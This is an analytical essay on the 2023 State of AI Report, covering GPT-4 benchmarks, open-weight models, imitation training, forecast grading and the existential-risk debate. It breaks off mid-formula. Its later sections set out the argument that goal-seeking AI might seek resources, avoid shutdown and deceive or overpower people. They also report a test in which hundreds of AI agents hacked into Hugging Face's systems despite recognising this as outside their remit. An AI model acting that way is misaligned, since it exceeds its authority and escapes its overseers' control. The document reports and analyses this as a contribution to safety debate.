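# The State of AI Report 2023: GPT-4, Open Models and the Existential Risk Debate

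## Who produced the 2023 State of AI Report, and how does it work?

The State of AI Report is a free slide deck that reviews a year of artificial intelligence in research, business, politics and safety. The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth started it in 2018, and a new edition has appeared every year since. The sixth, published on 12 October 2023, covers the year in which ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, made language models a consumer product and governments began to discuss AI as a possible threat to human survival. In the TIME article *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, Perrigo (2023) called the report a popular bellwether for the AI industry.

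### The authors, and the one who left

Benaich has a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research and runs Air Street Capital, a London venture capital firm that backs young AI companies. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and later the investment platform Plural. They led the first five editions together. Only Benaich's name appears on the cover of the sixth, *State of AI Report* (2023), but three people from Air Street also worked on the report. Othmane Sebbouh, a doctoral student in machine learning in Paris, was working on his third edition. Corina Gurau, a former applied scientist at the self-driving company Wayve, and Alex Chalmers, who had advised technology companies, including AI labs, at the consultancy Milltown Partners, were working on their first.

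Benaich also thanks 25 reviewers from outside the writing team, up from six the year before. They include Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, Alex Kendall of Wayve and Karim Beguir of InstaDeep, who all led companies that the report covers.

Benaich (2023) wrote in the launch post, *State of AI Report 2023*, that Hogarth had stepped back from writing because he was on secondment as chair of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, a unit set up to assess the risks of the most capable models. The same day, the firm's newsletter, Air Street Press (2023), sent out a launch essay describing the team as "one member short".

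Before he took the government job, Hogarth had written publicly about those risks in an April 2023 Financial Times essay on what he called "God-like AI". He meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match and then exceed people across all economically valuable work. According to the summary and excerpt on Longreads, a site that recommends long journalism, he warned that such a system could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He asked companies to slow the race, cooperate, spend more on making AI safe and accept some government oversight. Hogarth saw two paths to disaster, one that already harms particular groups of people and another that could quickly affect all life on Earth. To illustrate the second, he borrowed a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The UN asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic and specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic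 and harmless to fish. The system finds a catalyst that meets every condition but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

The deck continued to cover such dangers after Hogarth left. The Safety section of the 2023 edition has at least fifteen slides of content, compared with twelve in the last edition he co-wrote.

### The deck and its vocabulary

The deck has five parts: Research, Industry, Politics, Safety and Predictions. The first two fill slides 11 to 120 of about 160. A typical slide has a headline, a summary of two or three sentences and a few bullet points. The headlines are often verdicts, such as "GPT-4 is out and it crushes every other LLM, and many humans". Benaich describes the deck as a compilation of the most interesting things the team had seen. He gives no rule for choosing what to include, so a topic's absence is weak evidence about its importance.

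A large language model (LLM) is a model that developers train to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, and usually train further to follow instructions. Training sets the values of billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights. A model is open-weight if the developer lets anyone download these numbers, and proprietary if the developer keeps them private and sells access through its own service. Benaich often calls open-weight models "open source", which is generous because the licence may restrict use and the developer may not release the training data. In places he writes "open(ish)" instead.

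Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the technique that turned raw LLMs into usable chatbots. Its steps run in this order:

1. Developers take an LLM that has already learned from a mass of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt.
3. People rank those answers from better to worse.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any answer as a person would.
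5. The developers adjust the first model, by trial and error, so that its answers earn higher scores.

The LLM therefore learns from human judgment indirectly, through the reward model's approximation of it. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed the modern form of this method in 2017 for agents that played Atari games. *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) noted that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, required about 20,000 hours of human feedback but less than 2% of the computing used to originally train GPT-3, its underlying model.

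RLHF is one method of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment and existential risk are both important in the 2023 deck, but its two-slide glossary has no entry for either.

### The Safety part was a year old

The report's Safety section dates from 2022, although some announcements of the 2023 edition presented it as new. It fills slides 94 to 106 of the 2022 deck, and Benaich refers back to it on slide 13 of the 2023 deck. Air Street Press later confirmed, in a retrospective on the series, that no edition before 2022 had a dedicated section. The scope widened in 2023, when the glossary entry for AI safety changed from a field concerned with the "catastrophic risks" of future AI to one covering risks from "minor to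 catastrophic".

Benaich and Hogarth started counting AI safety researchers before the section existed. Their 2021 edition found fewer than 100 at large AI labs. In the launch post for the next edition, *State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) put the figure at about 300. Some of this growth may come from a wider count. Slide 98 of the 2022 deck gives the same 300 as the number of researchers working full-time on AI safety, without limiting it to large labs, and the slide also includes new non-profit groups. According to the retrospective, the estimates annoyed several technology companies, but none would supply an accurate higher figure.

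### What Air Street owned

On slide 160, the authors declare that they invest in or advise companies whose work they cite. They don't name the companies but refer readers to Air Street's online portfolio. The 2022 declaration was slightly more specific, naming Hogarth's stakes in the AI developer Anthropic and the defence company Helsing.

Air Street Capital certainly held one company in the 2023 deck at the time, Samaya AI. UKTN's *Air Street Capital lands £97m for AI fund* (2023) listed it among the second fund's investments a month before the launch, and slide 24 features research in which Samaya took part. A later version of Air Street Capital's portfolio page lists Adept, Exscientia and Recursion under the first fund, which invested from 2019 to 2022. Adept, which built AI agents, was still independent in October 2023, so the firm almost certainly still held its stake. Exscientia and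 Recursion, both drug discovery companies, had been publicly traded since 2021, so Air Street could have sold some or all of its shares.

Wayve and Synthesia, a maker of AI video avatars, are harder to classify. The page lists them under "pre-Air Street", which suggests that Benaich invested in them himself early on. But ElevenLabs, founded in 2022, is listed there too, so the heading can't be a strict guide to dates.

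The coverage of portfolio companies isn't all flattering. Wayve gets two slides and Synthesia gets one, full of favourable usage figures, but slide 146 says Adept "skipped safety entirely" when it released a model. The main weakness is that none of these slides mentions the stake. The declaration also omits Air Street's own investors. Tech.eu's *Air Street Capital's $121M Fund II backed by Spotify founder* (2023) reported that the backers of its new fund included people from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Hugging Face and Wayve. Benaich was thus ranking the products of companies whose staff had invested with him. This doesn't show that the investments changed a verdict, but a reader would want to know about them.

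### How the authors grade their own forecasts

Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months. A year later, the authors reprint them with a grade and a line of evidence for each. The accuracy page on the series' website, State of AI Report (2026), grades each forecast as a hit, a partial or a miss. A partial pointed in the right direction but failed a specific condition, for example because a threshold "was approached but not crossed". The authors admit on the same page that grading involves judgment, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partials. They made 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and had graded all of them by the 2026 edition. They count 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

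Slide 10 of the 2023 deck shows how much room that judgment leaves. In 2022 Benaich and Hogarth had predicted that someone would train a leading language model on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, and that this would prove the value of larger datasets over larger models. Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The evidence for a "YES" is that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, reportedly learned from 13 trillion:

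13 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 9.3

Ten times the data would have been 14 trillion tokens, and Benaich gives the multiple as 9.3 on slide 27. The 13 trillion figure also came from a leak that OpenAI had not confirmed. Because the model's size is a company secret, the model can't prove much about the importance of data relative to size. Under the definition on the accuracy page, the prediction is a partial at best.

Another forecast marked "YES" on that slide was that more than $100 million would go to organisations dedicated to alignment. The only evidence is that Anthropic raised up to $4 billion. Anthropic does safety research, but it also builds and sells frontier models, so calling it "dedicated" to alignment is a stretch. The State of AI Report 2023 counts five of the nine 2022 forecasts as correct.

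The ten forecasts in the 2023 deck received their grades from Benaich and Chalmers (2024), in *State of AI Report*:

| Forecast of October 2023 | Published grade | Evidence in the 2024 deck |
|---|---|---|
| A Hollywood-grade production uses generative AI for visual effects | Hit | Netflix and HBO productions, "largely badly" |
| Authorities investigate a generative AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election | Partial | Not yet, but time remained |
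| Self-improving agents far surpass the best results in a complex environment | Miss | Not yet |
| Technology listings recover, with at least one major AI company going public | Partial | The chipmaker Cerebras had filed to list |
| A group spends over $1 billion training one model | Miss | Not quite yet |
| US or UK competition regulators investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit | Both were investigating |
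| Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit | Summit commitments stayed voluntary |
| Financial institutions launch debt funds for AI chips | Miss | No one had taken the debt route |
| An AI-generated song reaches the Billboard top ten or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | Hit | "Heart on My Sleeve"; another song at number 27 in Germany |
| A large AI company acquires a maker of chips for running models | Hit | Large companies were building their own chips |

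Perrigo's article, published the evening before the launch, includes a forecast that trouble with enforcement and interpretation would stop the EU's AI Act from becoming a widely adopted model for regulation. That forecast is not in the published deck's list of predictions. Perrigo probably had an advance copy, and the prediction was dropped before release, so it was never graded.

The worst of the published grades is the one for the chip forecast. In 2023 Benaich predicted that a large AI company would acquire a chip company. The 2024 deck changed "acquires" to "acquires or builds" and cited only evidence of building: reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was raising money for chips, and in-house chips at Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The new wording also left the prediction with no risk of being wrong, because slide 81 of the 2023 deck had already reported that large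 cloud companies were developing such hardware. The authors state on their accuracy page that they never edit a forecast after publication. Their online scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), notes that the 2024 deck broadened this one but still counts it as a hit.

The forecast about a song wasn't met either. Benaich and Chalmers wrote that "Heart on My Sleeve" had already met it the year before, but they gave no chart position for the song, and an event that precedes a forecast can't fulfil it. A number 27 position in Germany doesn't count because the forecast specified a different chart and rank.

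No investigation related to the election had happened when the deck came out on 10 October 2024, a few weeks before the vote. The scorecard marked this forecast as partial, although it marked the forecasts about agents and billion-dollar training runs as misses because they had not happened yet. It still had the line about there being time left in 2026.

At least one doubtful grade counts against the authors. They marked the debt-fund forecast as a miss on the grounds that nobody had used debt, although slide 117 of their own 2023 deck records a $2.3 billion debt facility that CoreWeave, a cloud company, raised to buy chips. A loan to one company isn't a fund, so the miss is defensible, but they graded the song forecast less strictly. If the chip, song and election forecasts become misses and the other grades stand, the 2023 edition has three hits, one partial and six misses. With half credit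 for the partial, it scores 35%, compared with the authors' own figure of 60%.

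## What did the report say about GPT-4 and its open rivals, and has it held up?

Most of the deck describes AI as it stood in October 2023, with forecasts only in the last few slides. The Research part begins with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. On slide 12 Benaich calls it the "uncontested most generally capable AI model", and the executive summary describes a "capabilities chasm" between proprietary models and the next-best open ones. He was right that GPT-4 led, though some of the figures he cited don't mean what the slide implies. The gap between proprietary and open models has since shrunk to a matter of months.

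### How good was GPT-4?

Nearly all the evidence on slide 12 comes from OpenAI itself. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, its predecessor in ChatGPT. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 48.1%. Human judges also compared the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them.

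The headline's claim that GPT-4 "crushes" many humans is true only for some exams. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, and ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site. On the writing section of the GRE, the US graduate school admissions test, it scored no better than GPT-3.5.

The slide's best-known figure comes from the Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many US states must pass to practise. According to the slide, GPT-4 "scores 90%" and GPT-3.5 10%. These are percentile ranks, and OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 had done better than about 90% of human candidates. GPT-4 actually scored 298 points out of 400, or 74.5%, and GPT-3.5 scored 213, or 53%.

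Even as a percentile, 90 is doubtful. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for its source and found none in OpenAI's documentation. The nearest thing was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the simulated exam. Their figure matches a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, and most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez placed the same score among other groups of candidates:

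| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores are normally distributed. For the whole exam among those who passed, Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th. Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same accuracy as the original, but had less confidence in the essay score. The essay graders were lawyers with no reported training in marking the bar exam. They had no official marking scheme, and at first they knew which essays GPT-4 had written.

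Two of the original researchers, the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, rejected the criticism. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported their reply that the 90th percentile was conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set students back. Neither point addresses the repeat candidates, so Martínez's argument is stronger. Still, GPT-4 scored well above 270, the most common pass mark. Martínez's comparison also lowers GPT-3.5, to about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the jump to GPT-4's 62nd is still very large. Slide 12 doesn't mention the dispute, although Reuters published its story more than four months before the deck came out.

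The slide also reports that GPT-4 is factually correct "40% more often" than the best earlier ChatGPT model. This comes from the launch page, where OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 scored 40% higher on internal tests designed to provoke mistakes. The technical report gives what looks like the same result as a gain of 19 percentage points. If both are right, the scores follow:

GPT-3.5: 19 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 48%

GPT-4: 48 + 19 ≈ 67%

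So GPT-4 would still have got about a third of these deliberately hard questions wrong. The tests were private, and outsiders couldn't repeat them.

Benaich's claim in the executive summary that GPT-4 validated the power of RLHF goes further than the evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, so RLHF contributed little to the exam results. RLHF did clearly improve GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, a public test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, where the version without it was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. However, RLHF also made GPT-4's confidence in an answer a much poorer guide to whether the answer was correct. Before RLHF, it had been a good one.

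### "Vibes" and secrecy

People outside the labs had trouble comparing models. Slide 32 describes two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM scores both open and proprietary models on 42 tasks with 59 measures, and Hugging Face's covers only open ones. According to Benaich, users tended to ignore both and trust their "vibes", the impression a model made on them in their own work. His evidence is thin, since he cites only X, which he jokingly calls the "omniscient machine learning source of truth". Still, it was reasonable to worry about relying on vibes, because nobody can reproduce someone else's impression of a chatbot, and the chatbots kept changing. Slide 36 reports research in which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 differed on maths questions and coding, although OpenAI didn't announce such changes.

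Users also knew little about the models they were comparing. OpenAI's technical report left out GPT-4's size, architecture, training hardware and compute, dataset construction and training method. The company cited competition and safety, and said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh these against the scientific value of openness. Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2, its most capable LLM, and Anthropic published no technical report for its Claude models. On slide 16, Benaich says readers "can choose what to believe" about the motives, and calls the GPT-4 report the "nail in the coffin" of published research on the best LLMs.

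He exaggerates when he writes that it contained no useful information for researchers. OpenAI described how it had forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, using the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computing used in training, L is the model's error in predicting the next token, and c is the error that would remain no matter how much computing was used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. Competitors learned from this that a very expensive training run need not be a gamble, but they didn't learn how to build the model.

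The report filled the remaining gaps with rumour. On slide 27, Benaich quotes George Hotz, founder of the start-up tiny corp, who described GPT-4 as a mixture model with eight sets of weights and 220 billion parameters. Such a model, known as a mixture of experts, uses only some of its sets of weights for each token. If Hotz meant 220 billion parameters in each set, the total would be at most 8 × 220 billion, or 1.76 trillion. Benaich calls this the most plausible rumour and writes that Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming library PyTorch, "confirmed" it. Chintala worked at Meta, so he could at most confirm that he had heard the same rumour. Benaich also infers that, if the rumours were true, "no fundamental innovation" lay behind GPT-4. His heading, "meme truth?", suggests he knew how weak this evidence was, yet he used leaked figures from the same slide to grade one of his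 own forecasts as correct.

### Llama and the open models

Meta was more open with LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, which it trained only on public data and released in February 2023. Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, and that the largest was competitive with the best models DeepMind and Google had described in 2022. Although the paper calls the models "released openly", Meta gave the weights only to researchers who asked for them, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Someone soon leaked the weights online, which made the restriction on access ineffective. People debating AI risk already disagreed about whether such releases were dangerous.

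Slide 18 lists the models that followed LLaMA. The AI company Together set out to reproduce LLaMA with fully open data in a project called RedPajama. The start-up MosaicML released MPT-30B, a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B, and the French start-up Mistral AI released a 7-billion-parameter model that Benaich calls the strongest small one. Hobbyists and academics adapted LLaMA itself, helped by a technique called LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The slide presents all this as a movement that LLaMA set off, which is a little unfair to earlier projects such as BLOOM, a public model released in 2022.

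Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and this time allowed commercial use, except by companies whose products had more than 700 million users at the time of release. That clause excluded almost nobody but a few of Meta's largest competitors. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 40% more than its predecessor, and released in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta held back a fourth version, with 34 billion, because the team hadn't had time to test it enough for harmful behaviour. Although Meta was the leading open-weight developer, it too kept some details secret, describing the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, without any from its own products.

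Slide 19 judges the largest version "competitive with ChatGPT on most tasks except for coding". The comparison that Touvron and colleagues published bears this out, but it has scores for GPT-3.5 on only three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.8% | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 29.9% | 48.1% | 67.0% |

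GPT-4's maths score somewhat overstates its ability, because OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in the model's training data. Even so, the last column is stronger evidence of a chasm than anything on slide 12. The best-known open-weight model had roughly caught up with the free version of ChatGPT but was far behind the paid one.

### Could open models catch up by copying?

In 2023 many developers thought they had found a shortcut to ChatGPT's quality, which was to fine-tune an open model on ChatGPT's answers, a method known as imitation training. The makers of Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained this way, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and some people in the industry concluded that proprietary models would soon have no advantage.

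Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their broad dataset had nearly 90,000 examples, mostly conversations that users had posted online. A narrower dataset had about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of general knowledge. The team ran standard benchmarks on the models and had about 70 crowd workers compare their answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which.

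The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, but benchmark scores did not improve similarly. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before any imitation training, 15 after training on the broad data, and 27 after training on the narrow data. ChatGPT scored 31.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style from the broad data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitator answered a technical question about machine learning in the same confident format as ChatGPT and got it completely wrong. This is much better evidence against judging by vibes than anything on slide 32, since people without the time or knowledge to check an answer evidently rated it higher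 for how it sounded.

Gudibande and colleagues explained the result by arguing that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first stage, when it learns from roughly a thousand times more text than their imitation data contained. Fine-tuning mostly teaches it to bring out what it already knows. If the copied answers contain facts the model never learned, fine-tuning may even train it to guess. Larger base models, however, did steadily better on the benchmarks. The team concluded that open developers should focus on improving base models, through more scale or better data, and that matching ChatGPT by imitation alone would take an enormous and far more varied dataset.

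Benaich gets this conclusion right on slide 14 but misstates the findings behind it. He writes that larger models "benefit from using imitation data", but the 13-billion-parameter model got worse on Natural Questions when it trained on the broad set. His headline adds that "RLHF is still king", but the experiments didn't test RLHF, which the paper lists as something that might change its results.

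### What small datasets could do

Two other results in the deck seem to point the other way, because they achieved a lot with very little data. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no RLHF. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the resulting model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. It also beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples.

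Zhou and colleagues concluded, much as the Berkeley team had, that a model learns almost everything in pre-training and needs fine-tuning mainly for style. The 43% figure needs some care because it measures preference, which style had distorted in the Berkeley work. It also means that GPT-4 won outright in the other 57%.

The second result is phi-1, a Python-writing model from Microsoft with only 1.3 billion parameters. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained it on about 7 billion tokens. Most were code from the web, filtered for educational value, and the rest were textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Training took four days on eight chips. The model scored 50.6% on the coding benchmark HumanEval, slightly above GPT-3.5 itself.

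Much of that success came on problems that resembled the exercises. By the paper's strictest measure of similarity, 71 of the 164 test problems had a close match among the exercises. Phi-1 solved 81.7% of those but only 26.9% of the other 93, where StarCoder, an open model about twelve times its size, solved 29.0%. Gunasekar and colleagues then removed the matching exercises and retrained the model, which again scored 50.6% overall. They took this as proof that the test hadn't leaked into the training data. The result makes plain copying unlikely, but the uneven scores suggest that phi-1 was specialised for short textbook problems. Gunasekar and colleagues also stressed that the task was narrow. Benaich has since read the small-model results in the same way, writing in an online summary of the edition that they supported specialisation "rather than universal equivalence with larger models".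 Phi-1 therefore resembles the narrow experiment at Berkeley, where imitation had worked.

### How far behind are open models now?

The gap between GPT-4 and open models lasted less than a year after the 2023 report came out. In the 2024 edition, Benaich and Chalmers reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, was the first open model to catch up with the best proprietary ones. Meta had done roughly what the Berkeley team recommended, training a model with almost six times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2 on more than seven times as much text.

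OpenAI moved ahead of its open rivals again in maths and coding in September 2024, when it previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek caught up in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone could download and use commercially. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model solved 79.8% of the problems in a US mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1.

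Since then, the useful measure of the gap between open and proprietary models has been time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public proprietary models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Raschka's comparison excludes the proprietary labs' unreleased models, so the real gap may be greater. The 2023 edition also did not anticipate the challenge from China, as slides 17 to 19 name developers in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates but none in China.

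How the Chinese developers got so close is now a diplomatic dispute. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation in this sense is a newer name for imitation training. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

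If the official is right, imitation may be more promising than the Berkeley study suggested. But the study's result applied to weak base models and a modest amount of general conversation. The Chinese companies have strong base models, and "industrial-scale" copying is what broad imitation would require, according to the study. DeepSeek's own experiments also suggest that imitation can teach a particular skill to a base model far better than LLaMA. It fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written out step by step. One with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the same competition problems, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without R1's examples.

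The study's business advice has held up less well. Gudibande and colleagues thought that companies with a large lead in capability were best placed to keep it, and rated imitation a "moderate concern" for them. American labs and officials now treat it as a serious one. Gudibande and colleagues did note that an imitator can't get much beyond the model it copies. A lag of a few months is what we would expect if companies depend on copying, but also if they have good engineers who read the same research and start a little later. Cutting off their access to the American models would help distinguish these explanations, since the lag should grow sharply if they rely mainly on copying.

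## How did the report present the dispute over existential risk?

On slide 139, Benaich turns from what AI models could do to the harm they might cause. He tells readers to take the whole Safety part "with a grain of salt", because nobody agrees on how much risk AI poses over a reasonable time horizon. The slide includes a diagram from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the non-profit Center for AI Safety and two colleagues. The paper sorts the dangers by cause. People might deliberately use AI to do great harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Companies or countries in a race might release systems before making them safe. A careless organisation might have an accident or let a dangerous model leak. Or a "rogue" system might escape its developers' control. The debate on the next few slides is mostly about rogue systems.

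According to the executive summary, the debate over existential risk had "reached the mainstream for the first time". Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), who doubted its importance, agreed in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the subject went mainstream in 2023, and pointed to mentions by 10 Downing Street and in a White House strategy document. "First time" slightly overstates the change, because Brookings, a US think tank, notes that the physicist Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers were already voicing the concern in 2014. The novelty in 2023 was that governments and the heads of AI companies joined in.

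### Two public statements

Benaich calls *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) the "main flashpoint". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published this open letter in March. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Benaich says the pause would let safety research catch up, but his summary leaves out the audits and the regulators.

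He also misdescribes the signatories as 30,000 "researchers and industry figures". The number is about right, with the total now at 31,810, but anyone could sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures when the letter came out. Two days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute reported over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Some early signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute said it had not been ready to check names when the letter spread on social media, and that it had since improved its process.

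The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". (Benaich misquotes the ending as "nuclear wars".) Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories at launch, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre confirmed each signatory by email or in person, and Meta's leaders had not signed.

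Benaich calls this statement "milder" than the letter. It does demand less, because it proposes no specific action, but its claim is starker. It warns of extinction, while the pause letter warns of losing control of civilisation and never uses the word "extinction". Benaich also writes, without giving evidence, that the lab leaders signed "in response to growing community pressure". The centre itself explains that people found these worries hard to voice, and that a short statement would show them how many others shared them.

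### Why a machine might seek control

Two of the best-known signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. As Benaich summarises them, both had come to expect superintelligent AI sooner than before, and both feared that systems pursuing goals on their own would develop harmful sub-goals. The reasoning goes like this:

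1. Developers give a system a goal and let it choose the steps.
2. Some steps help with almost any goal, such as getting more money, computing power or access, and staying switched on.
3. A good enough planner will find those steps, although nobody asked for them.
4. If people stand in the way, deceiving or overpowering them becomes one more useful step.

The argument assumes that training fails to remove the tendency and that the system is capable enough to win, but it doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to dislike anyone. Most of the disagreement is about the two assumptions, though slide 142 devotes more space to objections to having the discussion at all.

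### Can anyone test the claim?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were entering a danger zone. Benaich quotes the first two questions but omits the third, which is the easiest to answer. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but researchers can test the steps that would lead to it by checking whether a model can hack, copy itself or deceive, and whether it tends to. Slide 145 describes a DeepMind proposal for such tests.

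François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a different objection, which Benaich puts under the same heading. Chollet said that no existing model or technique could threaten humanity with extinction, even if developers scaled it up far into the future. This is a prediction about what current methods can do, so he evidently thought evidence could bear on the question.

Some evidence has since come from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, described in *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Agents in the test got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. The research groups METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. Some of them recognised that this cheating was unethical and outside their remit, but joined anyway. This looks a lot like steps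 1 to 3 above, since the agents had a score to reach and took access that nobody had offered. However, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and was asking them to hack things, which made such behaviour more likely. One break-in is also weak evidence about whether any system could defeat humanity as a whole, so Andreessen's complaint still has some force on that point.

### Is it too early to work on safety?

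LeCun thought it premature to discuss making advanced AI safe before anyone had a basic design for "even dog-level AI". Elsewhere he compared such discussion to worrying about the safety of jet engines in 1920. Engineers made aircraft safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing them, and he expected AI to be made safe the same way.

The comparison with aircraft assumes that people can survive and learn from every failure along the way. Engineers can redesign a plane after a crash, but Hinton and Bengio worry about a failure that would leave nobody able to redesign anything. LeCun can reply that such a failure is implausible, but then he is disputing the size of the risk, and the timing argument adds nothing to his case.

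LeCun's own research programme also makes it hard to justify putting safety off. In a Paris lecture that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" instead of made safe by fine-tuning, as LLMs are. If safety depends on the design, researchers need to think about it before they choose one. And while LeCun maintains that scaling up LLMs won't produce human-level AI, the 2026 edition reports that they have solved mathematical problems that professional researchers had failed to solve. It reports less impressive results for robots, which are closer to what LeCun had in mind when he brought up dogs. But companies now run LLM agents that can do damage on real computer networks, so there are already systems that need to be made safe.

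### The problem with infinite costs

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, called the discussion "unhinged". She complained in the MIT Technology Review article *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023) that worried people had put "an infinite cost" on extinction, and that this made it impossible to discuss any other outcome rationally.

She is right about the arithmetic. The usual way to compare risks is by expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be:

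expected loss = p × L

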